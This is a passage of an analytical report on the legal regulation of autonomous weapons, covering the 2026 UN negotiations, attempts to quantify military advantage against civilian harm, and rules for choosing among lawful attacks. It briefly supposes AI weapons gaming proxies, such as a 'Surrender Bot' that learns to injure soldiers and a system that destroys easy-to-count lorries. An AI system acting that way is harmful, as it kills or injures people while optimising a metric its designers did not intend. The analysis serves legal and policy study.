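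GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of December 2025, described a system that "can identify, select, and engage a target". Before adoption, the chair read out the group's understanding of the final wording, which is recorded in the United Nations transcript of 4 September. On that understanding, a system is judged by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon that selects its own targets within a class is covered. The text treats a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, differently if the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined that group themselves.

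On that reading, a weapon that applied Zając's price tags to any tank in a sector would be a lethal autonomous weapon under the text, but one sent against a tank column that the staff had already identified might not be. This resembles Sari's point that a weapon with no targets left to select is not autonomous.

### The dispute over human review

The provisions on the human role were the hardest to agree on. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September, said that paragraphs 34 to 37 formed a package, and moved them to an informal session that evening. He had already deleted an earlier paragraph because some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties. Switzerland called the revised draft a minimum and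 warned against diluting it further.

Further changes followed. Austria's delegate told the United Nations meeting that a few delegations had brought many changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

Accounts differ on which safeguards the UN text lost. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia forced out several, including a requirement for humans to review targets selected by artificial intelligence. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Its list of deletions includes the references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, but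 not human review of targets. It adds that the text now covers only IHL, where it previously covered all international law.

The two accounts are compatible. States could have removed a specific duty to check each machine-selected target but kept the general statement, which Human Rights Watch welcomes, that legal compliance requires human control and judgement. On the third view, the specific duty is the valuable part. Nearly everyone can accept a general requirement of human judgement, because a commander who sets limits in advance has also exercised judgement.

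Türkiye put that interpretation on record before the text was adopted. In the United Nations transcript, its delegate says that the references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control. Türkiye also read one paragraph as allowing autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. Russia told the later meeting that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. Neither statement binds other governments, but a consensus text will be hard to enforce against parties that announced such readings when they joined it.

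The other deletions also affect the scholars' arguments. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that human rights law offers a better legal basis for human control than IHL does. A text confined to IHL leaves less room for that argument, although the chair's phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict" may leave some. Deleting the reference to ethics removes the most natural place to raise a concern about mercy. Without explainability or traceability in the text, it is harder to insist that an officer be able to see why software ranked one target above another.

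### The November review conference

Support for a treaty grew during the year. In August the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the Convention that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. By early September the number had risen to 70, which Human Rights Watch notes is a majority, but a majority is not enough under a consensus rule.

At the Convention's Seventh Review Conference, which began in Geneva on 16 November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, but the proposal failed. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, around 100 countries supported introducing binding rules fairly soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those that opposed the approach.

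The conference agreed on a compromise early on Saturday 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of governmental experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate, and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations the month before in a UN General Assembly committee resolution.

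The mandate is firmer than the experts' previous one because they must now develop the instrument itself, not just its elements. It takes the main question about human judgement no further than the September text did. Until states agree on more, a government that wants to field a weapon that screens and ranks its own targets remains subject to existing IHL and its own policy, and governments interpret both differently.

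## Can military advantage be expressed as one number?

A machine that ranks attacks by military advantage must assign each attack a number, which it also uses to check whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Critics object that civilian lives and military gains cannot be measured in the same unit, and that the value of an attack depends on a plan that keeps changing. Defenders reply that commanders already trade gains against lives when they accept one attack and refuse another, so an exchange rate exists even if no one writes it down.

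### Unlike quantities

In 2000 a committee advised the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN tribunal for crimes in the former Yugoslavia, on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. It estimated that about 500 civilians had died in 10,484 strike sorties, and did not recommend that the prosecutor investigate any incident.

The committee considered the proportionality rule easy to state but hard to apply, because the comparison is "often between unlike quantities and values". Nobody may bomb a refugee camp because the people in it knit socks for soldiers, and a farmer ploughing nearby should not make an ammunition dump immune. For harder cases, the committee listed four unresolved questions:

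- What relative values do the military advantage and the harm to civilians have?
- What belongs in each total?
- Over what time and area should the attacker measure them?
- How much danger must the attacker's own forces accept to spare civilians?

It doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would choose the same relative values, and it expected commanders from different armies to disagree in close cases. It still thought reasonable commanders would often agree that an attack was clearly disproportionate. A designer who scores an attack has answered all four questions, perhaps without noticing the last three.

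The choice of what to include can decide the result. The committee examined, among other incidents, an attack on a railway bridge in Serbia that killed at least ten people on a passing train. NATO's reason was that the bridge carried supplies to Serb forces in Kosovo, so its military value came from the route and not from the bridge itself.

Suppose an enemy can supply its front over either of two bridges. Destroying one gains nothing while the other stands, but destroying both brings an advantage of 10. Each attack would cause a civilian harm of 2, and *p*, the highest acceptable ratio of harm to advantage, is 0.5. If a program scores the first attack alone, the advantage is zero and the attack fails the test. If it scores the two together, the total harm is 4 against a limit of 5, so both pass. But if the commander then drops the plan after one strike, that strike has harmed civilians without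 gaining any advantage. The program can't determine which score to use from information about the first bridge alone, however complete.

### The rate of exchange behind a decision

Suppose a commander would attack a depot if she expected four civilian deaths, but not if she expected six. Her limit for that depot is four or five deaths, even if she would refuse to say what a life is worth. The defenders are right that her choices imply a limit, and the harm limits that commanders might set in advance depend on this.

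A scale that covers depots, bridges and radars requires more than a limit for one depot, however. Her limits would have to be consistent across many targets and situations. A designer could avoid this problem by using the limits as the measure of advantage, so that an attack with a limit of ten deaths ranks above one with a limit of five. But a person would already have weighed every attack, and the machine could not use the measure to do any weighing of its own.

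The steps in the designs also require different kinds of measurement. Proportionality screening needs only a yes or no for each attack, and advantage ranking needs only an order. The minimisation test in the model by Zurek, Kwik and van Engers divides harm by advantage, so it needs a scale on which 8 is twice as much as 4.

Grades can put attacks in order of military advantage, but dividing harm by those grades is unreliable because the result depends on how the grades are numbered. Suppose officers grade advantage from 1 to 5 and prefer the attack with the lower ratio of harm to advantage. The first attack has a harm of 1 and a grade of 2, which gives a ratio of 0.5. The second has a harm of 2 and a grade of 5, which gives 0.4, so the second is preferred. If the officers had numbered the same five grades from 3 to 7, the ratios would be 0.25 and about 0.29, and the first would be preferred,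 even though neither attack has changed. Arkin's prototype avoids this problem because it uses its grades only to look up a ceiling on harm in a table.

### Goals that a machine can count

Alan Schuller, a US Marine Corps lieutenant colonel at the Naval War College, argues in *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill* (2019) that for the foreseeable future AI will require goals that people can describe in numbers. "Do not kill more than five civilians" is such a goal, if the system can recognise civilians. Programmers cannot describe "do the right thing" in numbers, so any figure they use for it is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they really want.

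Schuller compares two hypothetical weapons. The first is an unmanned submarine that hunts enemy submarines. Whether an object is an enemy submarine is a question of fact, and few civilians are present at the depths where the weapon operates. The system can also express its confidence as a percentage and compare it with a cut-off that people have chosen. Schuller thinks it might well comply with the rule of distinction.

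The second, which he calls "Surrender Bot", is a robot that learns to make enemy soldiers surrender. Fixed rules stop it from attacking anyone who is wounded or has surrendered. It learns to injure some soldiers because their screams make the others give up. Its designers could count surrenders, but they had no figure for unnecessary suffering, which the law also forbids.

Military advantage is only partly a question of fact. Observers can establish whether an attack cut a supply line, but not how many lives that result is worth. Schuller considers proportionality somewhat easier to quantify than suffering, because the law at least specifies what to weigh the harm against. People disagree endlessly over what counts as "excessive", but in his view it is still possible to draw a line. He also maintains that judging the lawfulness of an attack is by definition a human task, so he would not accept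 even a good number as a substitute for that judgment.

He does not think AI should simply be limited to tasks that are easy to quantify. That limit might remove much of the military benefit, since armed forces want these systems partly for fast and unpredictable decisions.

### Attempts to compute the balance

In the model by Zurek and colleagues, the advantage score combines narrower values, such as ground gained. These are easier to estimate than advantage as a whole, but someone has to weight them, and different kinds of advantage also lack a common unit.

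American officials quoted by the ICTY committee said NATO wanted its campaign to show that the alliance's opposition to Belgrade was serious, deter attacks on civilians in Kosovo, and damage Serbia's capacity to wage war. The Protocol doesn't assign weights to these aims, and it is doubtful whether the first is a military advantage.

Clara Maathuis, of the Open University of the Netherlands, instead uses simulation in *Agent-Based Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (2025). The model is made up of agents, pieces of software that each follow their own rules and respond to one another. It represents decision-makers, their surroundings, their mission objectives and the available intelligence. It is meant to help researchers and planners understand how people assess proportionality, not to control a weapon.

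A simulation of this kind could show whether a decision changes when the intelligence gets worse or civilians move closer. A decision that reverses after a small change in the inputs deserves more scrutiny. But running more scenarios cannot establish how many deaths destroying a bridge would justify. Maathuis acknowledges that advantage and harm are difficult to compare in quantifiable terms, but also cites the view that AI could make such judgements less subjective. Those judgements would still depend on somebody's choice of values.

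### How far experts agree

If military advantage and civilian harm had a widely understood rate of exchange, experts judging the same attack should name similar limits on acceptable harm. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019) tested this in an experiment reported in *Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*. The 1,483 participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public.

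Each participant read about two possible attacks by a country defending itself against an unjust invasion. One target was the enemy's general headquarters, whose loss would considerably weaken the enemy's ability to run the war. The other was a fairly small air base, one of three, whose loss would reduce air attacks in the area. Both were near densely populated districts. Participants were told that there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage, so that they would judge only proportionality.

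Participants who accepted the target as lawful could then permit the attack only if it killed no civilians, permit it for almost any number of civilian deaths, name the highest acceptable number, or decline to answer. The researchers also varied details that should not matter, such as which target came first. They had some participants first judge an attack that would kill 30 civilians to test whether that number influenced their later answers.

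The academics and officers understood the rule in general terms. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, and on average they allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. But their figures varied enormously. The "middle half" in the table runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile, so a quarter of the answers were lower and a quarter were higher.

| Group | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half | Air base: median | Air base: middle half |
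|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50–500 | 50 | 15–100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30–200 | 50 | 20–100 |
| Public | 47.5 | 10–100 | 40 | 12–100 |

These figures come only from people who named a number. For the headquarters, that was 66 academics, 99 officers and 196 members of the public.

Neither academic field nor combat experience explained the spread, but nationality made a difference. American academics and officers named higher limits than their foreign counterparts and agreed less with one another. Statman and colleagues link this to people's known tendency to become less sensitive to differences as numbers grow. However, no national group agreed closely. The researchers' practical test was whether the range covered by the middle half of a group's answers was no greater than the median. Every group failed, with ratios of range to median from 1.15 for non-American academics to 5.43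 for American officers, both for the headquarters.

The figure of 30 deaths influenced the academics and the public, but the researchers found no effect on officers. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020), the journal version of the study, concludes that the findings cast doubt on how reliably the rule protects civilians, even when warring parties try to follow it.

### What the spread means for choosing *p*

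The participants named limits on harm, which in the Zurek model equal *p* multiplied by the advantage. Two people can therefore name different limits because they disagree about *p* or about the advantage. If everyone scored the headquarters at 10, the middle half of the academics' answers would imply values of *p* from 5 to 50 deaths per unit of advantage. If everyone used the same *p*, the same answers would imply a tenfold disagreement about what the headquarters was worth. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. A follow-up could, if it described the advantage more concretely and asked participants to score it before they named a limit.

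There is no accepted value of *p* for engineers to find. The researcher Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan said of this coefficient, in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, "Nobody can actually say what this number should be". JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) considers a general quota impossible to formulate, but reports that some military manuals offer maximum ratios anyway. Such a ratio is a policy choice that the government adopting it has to defend.

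Engineers also cannot avoid the choice by training a model on expert answers. Common regression methods predict the average, which a few very large answers can dominate. The academics' average limit for the headquarters was 2,027 deaths, about 16 times their median. The officers' average was 11,448, more than 200 times their median. A model that learned those averages would permit attacks that most of the experts whose answers it was trained on would have refused. Training on the median would avoid this but give no reason to think the median is right.

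The experiment also weakens the claim that human judgement is the better standard. If a civilian's protection depends on which qualified officer is on duty, requiring an officer does not guarantee much. Supporters of human judgement can reply that the researchers asked for the kind of number critics think nobody can give. A real commander has advisers and fuller intelligence, and usually decides on one particular attack. That is a reasonable objection to treating the survey as a measure of how commanders perform, but it does not show whether commanders agree more closely in practice.

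A machine would easily do better than people in such a survey. Copies of the same program would agree perfectly, and an irrelevant number would influence them only if it was among their inputs. Statman and colleagues point out, however, that agreement is necessary but not sufficient for reliability, because experts can agree on a mistake. Copies of a program with the wrong *p* can also agree on a wrong answer.

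### Other ways to read the rule

The Israeli legal scholar Amichai Cohen draws a different lesson in a reply printed with the 2019 report by Statman and colleagues. He describes a view that states deliberately left "excessive" vague, and that the rule protects civilians mainly by requiring attackers to take care by gathering intelligence, planning to reduce harm, giving warnings and investigating afterwards. He says in the few cases where international courts convicted someone of breaking the rule, the attackers had also failed to take precautions. On this view, a weapon that computes a ratio precisely but never looks for a safer method of attack automates the less important part of the law.

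*In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the experiment, questions whether experts who disagree so widely can give practical guidance. It suggests understanding proportionality through virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses. If that is right, a better estimate of *p* would not help, because the rule would concern the attacker's attitude. People who think only the effects of an attack matter will not accept this.

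Mordechai Kremnitzer, another Israeli legal scholar, still wants to reduce the vagueness. In his reply to the experiment, he suggests translating military advantage into lives saved wherever possible, so that planners compare lives with lives. This would provide the missing common unit, but planners would have to predict how many deaths an attack would prevent, and the experiment's scenarios included a warning that nobody could do this with certainty. Planners would also have to decide whether saving one of their own soldiers justifies killing one enemy civilian, which is close to the ICTY committee's fourth question.

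His other suggestion, which requires no unit, is that commanders ask what loss among their own civilians they would accept as justified if the enemy stood to gain the same advantage. A person can use this question to check for bias, but a program would need another set of scores to use it.

### What a single score can hide

Even if advantage can be scored, a weighted sum can mislead because the total does not show which component contributed most. Suppose an attack on a broadcasting station scores 8 for advantage and 3 for expected harm. With *p* at 0.5, the limit on harm is 4, so the attack passes. But 5 of the 8 points come from an expected fall in public support for the war, and only 3 from disrupted military communications. The ICTY committee held that civilian morale is not a legitimate military objective. Without those 5 points, the limit is 1.5 and the attack fails, but an officer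 who sees only the total of 8 cannot tell.

A proxy for military advantage can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a commander wants to reduce the supplies that reach the enemy's front, and designers score attacks by the number of lorries they destroy. The enemy moves its supplies to the railway and leaves old lorries along the roads. The software keeps finding and destroying lorries, so the score rises every day while the same amount of supplies arrives. A count of targets destroyed may track the progress of a campaign reasonably well until a system starts to maximise it. From then on, the system selects whatever is easiest to count, including targets that no longer matter. Attacks on those targets raise the score without bringing any military advantage, and they may still kill civilians.

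Schuller gives a civilian parallel. If YouTube wanted to reduce racism among its users, it could count searches for racist slogans, but fewer searches would not necessarily mean less racism.

Expected values don't show the risk of rare disasters, because a certain harm of 5 and a 1% chance of a harm of 500 have the same expected value. If a force carried out a hundred independent attacks, each with that 1% chance, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%.

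A cut-off like the one in the Zurek model, set at 2%, would remove the disaster from the calculation. The program would then rank the second attack above one of equal advantage that is certain to injure one person slightly.

Scores that people assign by hand may have a similar bias. The researchers who ran the experiment suggest that people grow less sensitive to differences as numbers rise. If so, they may score 500 deaths as much less than a hundred times as bad as five. Suppose their scores follow the logarithm of the number of deaths, a common way to model this effect. Then 500 deaths would count as less than four times as bad as five, and a 1% chance of 500 deaths would count about a twenty-sixth as much as five certain deaths. A system trained on those scores would accept small risks of very many deaths even without a cut-off.

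### One overestimate acts twice

The legal screening and the ranking both use advantage, so an error in estimating it can distort both. Suppose an attack has a true advantage of 9 and a harm of 6. With *p* at 0.5, its limit on harm is 4.5, so it should fail the screening. If the software scores its advantage at 13 instead, the limit rises to 6.5 and the unlawful attack passes. It then also ranks above an attack that should pass, with an advantage of 8 and a harm of 3.

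In the full model by Zurek and colleagues, the minimisation test would reject the attack whose advantage was overestimated. Its ratio of harm to estimated advantage is about 0.46, compared with 0.375 for the sound attack. Without the overestimate, the first ratio would be 0.67. If the sound attack's harm were 3.8, its ratio would be 0.475, and the overestimated attack would be selected instead. The test therefore prevents the error only when the sound attack is better by a wide enough margin.

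When software ranks attacks by estimated military advantage, overestimated attacks move up the list, while underestimated ones move down or drop off it. Decision analysts call the result the optimiser's curse. Even if the estimates are correct on average, the highest one is likely to be too high.

If ten attacks each have a true value of 8, and software estimates those values with independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the highest estimate will be about 11 on average. With a hundred attacks, it will be about 13. A system that generates more options will therefore tend to overestimate its first choice by more, unless its estimates also improve.

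Screening adds to the effect. With the same size of error, the attack with a true advantage of 9 and a harm of 6 passes only if its estimated advantage reaches 12, which happens about once in fifteen times. If the list contains fifteen such attacks, the chance that at least one passes is nearly two in three. Any that passes has an estimate of at least 12, which an attack worth 8 has only about a 2% chance of reaching. The unlawful attacks that pass screening are therefore the ones with estimates high enough to lead the ranking.

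These figures assume that the errors are random. Kremnitzer warns that people also tend to exaggerate military advantage, and asks planners to count only the advantage they can realistically expect, not what they hope for. If the people who label the training data exaggerate, the software will learn from scores that are too high.

### Ways to limit the damage

One remedy is to replace single figures with ranges and test each attack at the cautious end. If the standard deviation of the error is 2, a designer might subtract 4 from every estimate of advantage before screening. The attack that the software scored at 13 then counts as 9, its limit falls to 4.5, and it correctly fails. But the sound attack falls from 8 to 4 and its limit to 2, so with a harm of 3 it is rejected too. Cautious ranges therefore protect civilians but also rule out some lawful attacks, especially where information is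 poor.

Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman discuss the same trade-off for human commanders. They suggest that states might avoid attacks in doubtful cases when national survival is not at stake, but note that restraint can also have a moral downside, such as leaving a state's own civilians exposed to attack.

A range for *p* could determine which cases a person must decide. The software might allow an attack that three-quarters of a panel of experts would permit, block one that three-quarters would forbid, and send everything in between to a commander. On the academics' figures for the headquarters, that middle zone runs from 50 to 500 deaths, and Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman say that the harm expected in most attacks lies between the extremes on which experts agree. So such a system might refer most of its difficult decisions to people, and it would need a reliable way to reach them. Treating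 the agreement of three-quarters of a panel as sufficient to kill civilians would also be a policy choice.

Listing the components separately shows what a single score would hide. The broadcasting station's 5 points for public support would appear on their own line, where a lawyer could strike them out before the proportionality test. Maathuis describes an earlier US Air Force simulation that showed the trade-off between mission effectiveness and collateral damage under different rules of engagement. Software that presents results this way doesn't need weights to reject an attack that is worse than another in every respect. But when one attack gains more ground and another disrupts more enemy activity, someone still has to choose between them. The harm estimate also needs a separate line for the worst plausible outcome, so that a 1% chance of 500 deaths stays visible beside the average.

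Statisticians reduce the optimiser's curse by pulling extreme estimates towards the average for similar cases. Suppose attacks of a certain type are worth 8 on average, and about half the variation in their estimates is error. An estimate of 13 then becomes 10.5, and with *p* at 0.5 an attack with a harm of 6 no longer passes. This correction requires records of what earlier attacks achieved. Staff can often see whether a bridge fell, but they have much more difficulty establishing how far its loss changed a battle.

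Independent estimates directly counter the double effect. If two separate systems each had to score the attack at 12 or more, its chance of passing would fall from about 1 in 15 to about 1 in 220. This holds only if their errors are unrelated. Two systems trained on the same officers' scores, or relying on the same mistaken intelligence report about a headquarters, will probably overestimate the same attack, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

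## Which of the lawful options should be chosen?

Suppose several attacks pass the screening, each lawful on its own, and their scores are accurate. Whether the weapon may simply choose the one with the greatest advantage depends on what the screening covered. If it covered only distinction, the weapon bans and proportionality, choosing by advantage alone settles a matter that Article 57 regulates through two duties that require comparing attacks, one on minimising harm and one on choosing between objectives. If the screening also covered those duties, the answer depends on how the designer turned "feasible" and "similar" into tests.

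### The case for taking the greatest advantage

The proportionality rule limits harm, and several attacks may fall within that limit. On this view, a commander may choose freely among them, and military forces naturally prefer the one that achieves most. The duty to take precautions does not remove this freedom, because it covers only feasible precautions, and a commander may reject a precaution that would reduce military advantage too much.

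Some lawyers go further and hold that proportionality is the only limit on the choice of weapon. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the Law Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, cites Danielle Infeld, who wrote in 1992 that the law of war never requires attackers to use their most discriminating weapon. Australia's 1994 military manual was milder, calling the choice of weapon "a command decision" and stating that forces with guided bombs could often lawfully use unguided ones, even if these might cause collateral damage.

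Supporters of this position also argue that a duty to use the most precise weapon would hold rich armies to a stricter standard than poor ones, although IHL treats the parties to a conflict as equals. They add that the duty might discourage states from developing precise weapons, since an army that owned none could lawfully use cheap, inaccurate ones.

Nasu (2025), in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, makes a more moderate case for giving commanders discretion. He argues that the duties depend on military objectives, the information and resources available at the time, and overall battlefield conditions. Fighting close to civilians therefore does not prove that an attacker neglected a feasible precaution.

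Cherry and Johnson (2020), two American military lawyers, say in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the duty to take precautions binds commanders, not their weapons. They see no legal objection to letting a weapon assess feasibility if the commander is reasonably certain that it can. That condition is hard to meet when the choice involves giving up advantage, because the weapon would have to assess how much the loss matters to the rest of the operation.

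### The case that the law governs the choice itself

The ICRC states in the report of an expert meeting that incidental harm is lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise it and did not expect it to be excessive. An attack can meet the second condition and fail the first, as the daytime attack on the supply depot did.

Quéguiner rejects the view that proportionality settles the choice of weapon. He concludes that states have no duty to buy the most precise weapons but must use those they own when practically possible. He answers the objection that this duty treats parties unequally by noting that "feasible" already ties the standard to each party's means. He answers the fear that states would stop developing precise weapons by arguing that armies want them mainly for their military benefits. Two forces that run identical software may therefore have to choose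 different attacks if only one of them has a precise weapon.

Precautions can also concern the time, place and direction of an attack. In the Second World War, the Allies bombed factories in occupied countries when the workers were away, though mostly to protect their own compatriots. In the 1991 Gulf War, commanders advised pilots to attack urban bridges along their length, so that stray bombs would fall in the river rather than on houses. This reduced the military advantage, because the damage tended to be in the middle of the bridge, where repairs are easier. A program ranking the approaches by lasting damage would have put a different one first. The example shows that armed forces sometimes give up advantage to spare civilians, but not that the law required it here.

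Taking one precaution does not excuse an attacker from taking the others. The International Law Association's study group (2017), in *Challenges of 21st Century Warfare*, agreed that an attacker who gives an effective warning must still take every other feasible precaution, including for civilians who ignore the warning. A program therefore cannot use a warning to justify choosing a more harmful attack.

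The wording of Article 57 supports this side. It lists the duty to minimise harm separately from the duty to refrain from disproportionate attacks, and the duty to minimise harm would add nothing if any proportionate attack were acceptable. But those who favour commanders' freedom are right that "feasible" lets commanders give some weight to military disadvantage, so the remaining disagreement is about how much weight to give it.

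### How much advantage a precaution may cost

When the United Kingdom signed the Protocol, it declared that "feasible" takes account of all the circumstances, including those relevant to the success of military operations. Quéguiner notes that this seemed to let attackers put military interests first. On ratification, the United Kingdom added humanitarian considerations to its declaration. The US Defense Department's manual, which Cherry and Johnson quote, also includes both military and humanitarian considerations.

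The British military manual lists factors that a commander should consider, including the importance and urgency of the target, the weapons available, the weather, the proximity of civilians and the risk to the commander's own troops, but it does not assign them weights. Fenrick (2009), in *Applying IHL Targeting Rules to Practical Situations*, finds no general agreement on the relative values of civilian losses and military advantage, and recommends that lawyers and soldiers clarify the rules by discussing case studies. Such discussions could give designers test cases, but they would not establish what percentage of military advantage every commander must be willing to give up.

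A commander's value of *p* offers a rough check on her choice between lawful attacks. With *p* at 0.5, she accepts one unit of harm only in return for at least two units of advantage. Suppose she can attack a depot in two ways. The harsher attack brings 8 units of advantage and 2 of harm, and the milder one brings 7.5 of advantage and 1 of harm. The harsher attack therefore adds one unit of harm for only half a unit of advantage. She would never launch a separate attack on those terms, so she can hardly claim that the milder attack gives up too much advantage. If the milder attack brought only 5.5 units of advantage, the extra unit of harm would add 2.5 units, and she could reject the milder attack without contradicting herself.

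No treaty prescribes this calculation, and it may be too lenient. The coefficient marks the point at which harm becomes excessive, but the duty is to minimise harm even below that point. The check is still useful because it compares the harsher attack's extra harm with its extra advantage. The ordinary proportionality test compares only total harm with total advantage, so an attack can pass even if it adds a lot of harm for little extra advantage.

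Time also affects what is feasible. Quéguiner reports claims that US procedures for estimating collateral damage in Iraq in 2003 worked fairly well for targets planned in advance, but poorly for targets that emerged suddenly, because staff had no time for precise assessments. Software that compares hundreds of attacks in a second would make lack of time a weaker excuse. It would not help if staff lacked information, such as whether anyone was still inside a building.

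### What makes two advantages "similar"

Now suppose that (8, 2) and (7.5, 1) are attacks on different targets, so that Article 57(3) applies. Quéguiner gives the example of a choice between attacking a telephone exchange and cutting transmission lines at vital points far from any town. If cutting the lines would bring a similar advantage, the attacker must do that. He expects the rule to matter more as communication networks become less centralised, because attackers will have more alternatives to a site in a city.

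Quéguiner treats the rule as binding, but accepts that two targets may never offer identical advantages in practice. That is a good reason not to read "similar" as "identical", since the rule would then almost never apply. Zurek and colleagues say their test covers "comparable" advantages, but their formula requires the two scores to be equal.

A test for equal advantage keeps both of these attacks, because 8 and 7.5 differ, and advantage ranking then picks (8, 2). A test with a 10% tolerance treats the two advantages as similar, because 7.5 is only 6.25% below 8. It then removes (8, 2), because the other attack would do half the harm. In the full model, the minimisation test would also remove (8, 2), but a weapon that relied on the equality test alone would carry it out.

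Advantage scores are inaccurate, which is a reason to allow some tolerance. If the software cannot reliably distinguish 8 from 7.5, the difference is a weak reason to accept twice the harm. But the 10% figure is not in the treaty, and the importance of a shortfall depends on the target. Destroying 10% less of an enemy fuel store than planned may matter little, while a crater 10% smaller than planned might leave a road open.

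To count as similar, two advantages must also be of the same kind. Suppose destroying a radar and destroying a supply depot both score 8. The radar attack would help aircraft get through, and the depot attack would slow the enemy's army. A program that compared only the scores would treat them as substitutes and delete the more harmful one, although the commander may need both. The program should therefore first check whether two attacks serve the same purpose, and only then compare how much they would achieve.

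The scores can also include an advantage that the law does not recognise. Suppose the extra half-point in (8, 2) comes from wrecking a civilian garage next to the target, because the enemy might use it later. The study group found no legal basis for counting this as an advantage. An object that might become a military objective is still civilian, so damage to it counts as harm. Without the half-point, both attacks score 7.5, and even the test for equality rules out the more harmful one.

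### How a tolerance can chain

A tolerance creates a different problem when there are more than two attacks. Suppose four attacks on different targets serve the same purpose, and their (advantage, harm) values are W (10, 4), X (9.2, 3), Y (8.4, 2) and Z (7.6, 1). All four are proportionate with *p* at 0.5. A program compares them in pairs and removes an attack if another does less harm and has an advantage no more than 10% lower.

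- X removes W, because its advantage is 8% lower.
- Y removes X, because its advantage is about 8.7% lower.
- Z removes Y, because its advantage is about 9.5% lower.

Only Z remains, although its advantage is 24% below W's and the program would not have classed the two as similar. This happens because each attack in a chain can be similar to the next without the first being similar to the last. With more attacks the gap could be larger, and after seven steps of exactly 10%, the remaining attack would have less than half the advantage of the first. Software that generates many slightly different options makes long chains more likely.

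The outcome can also depend on the order of the comparisons, although nothing in the law makes that order relevant. Suppose the program deletes attacks as it goes and starts at the bottom of the list. It first deletes Y in favour of Z. Z can't then displace X, because its advantage is about 17% lower and the margin is 10%, so the program keeps X and deletes W in favour of it. X and Z remain, and advantage ranking picks X. If the program had started at the top, only Z would have remained.

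A designer could prevent chaining by comparing every attack with the one that has the greatest advantage, but then adding an attack that the program does not pick can change its choice. Only W and X are within 10% of the highest score, 10, and X does less harm, so the program picks X. If staff add an attack with an advantage of 10.5 and an expected harm of 5, the lowest score that counts as similar rises from 9 to 9.45, which excludes X. The program then picks W, and the expected harm rises from 3 to 4. The highest score is also the one most likely to be an overestimate. The advantage the commander needs is a more stable reference point, provided she sets it before she sees the options.

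### Four selection rules compared

The table applies four rules to the same attacks.

| Rule | Choice between (8, 2) and (7.5, 1) | Choice among W, X, Y and Z | What the rule assumes | What it must measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest advantage | (8, 2) | W | Any harm below the legal limit is acceptable | The order of the attacks by advantage |
| Least harm above a required advantage | (7.5, 1) if the requirement is 7 | Z if the requirement is 7, Y if it is 8, X if it is 9 | Advantage beyond the requirement is worth no extra harm | The order by harm, and whether each attack meets the requirement |
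| Lowest ratio of harm to advantage | (7.5, 1) | Z | Half the advantage is acceptable for half the harm | Amounts of both, on scales with a true zero |
| Remove beaten attacks and show a person the rest | Shows both | Shows all four | Someone has the time and knowledge to choose | The order by advantage and the order by harm |

Strictly, none of these rules requires a common unit for harm and advantage. Even the ratio rule can measure harm in deaths and advantage in points, because doubling every advantage score halves every ratio and leaves their order unchanged. But the ratio rule comes closest to requiring a common unit, because it fixes how much harm must fall to offset a loss of advantage. It treats (10, 4) and (5, 2) as equally good, and there is no obvious basis for that exchange given the lack of agreement Fenrick describes.

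A rule that subtracted harm from advantage would need a common unit for the two. Each step from W to Z reduces harm by one unit and advantage by 0.8 units. The rule would select W if a unit of harm counted for less than 0.8 units of advantage, and Z if it counted for more. X and Y could at best tie with them, so a small change in the exchange rate around 0.8 would move the choice from one end of the list to the other. Screening for proportionality also requires someone to weigh harm against advantage, whichever selection rule follows.

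Choosing the option with the highest advantage is the simplest rule, and the hardest to defend when the comparative duties have not already narrowed the list. It selects W over Z, which adds three units of harm for 2.4 more units of advantage. A commander who requires two units of advantage for each unit of harm would need at least six more units of advantage to justify that choice.

The ratio rule, which Kwik and colleagues use for minimisation, avoids that exchange here, but it can be too restrictive. It selects (5.5, 1) over (8, 2), although the commander's own *p* would justify the extra harm of (8, 2). It also favours attacks that achieve very little, as option E showed.

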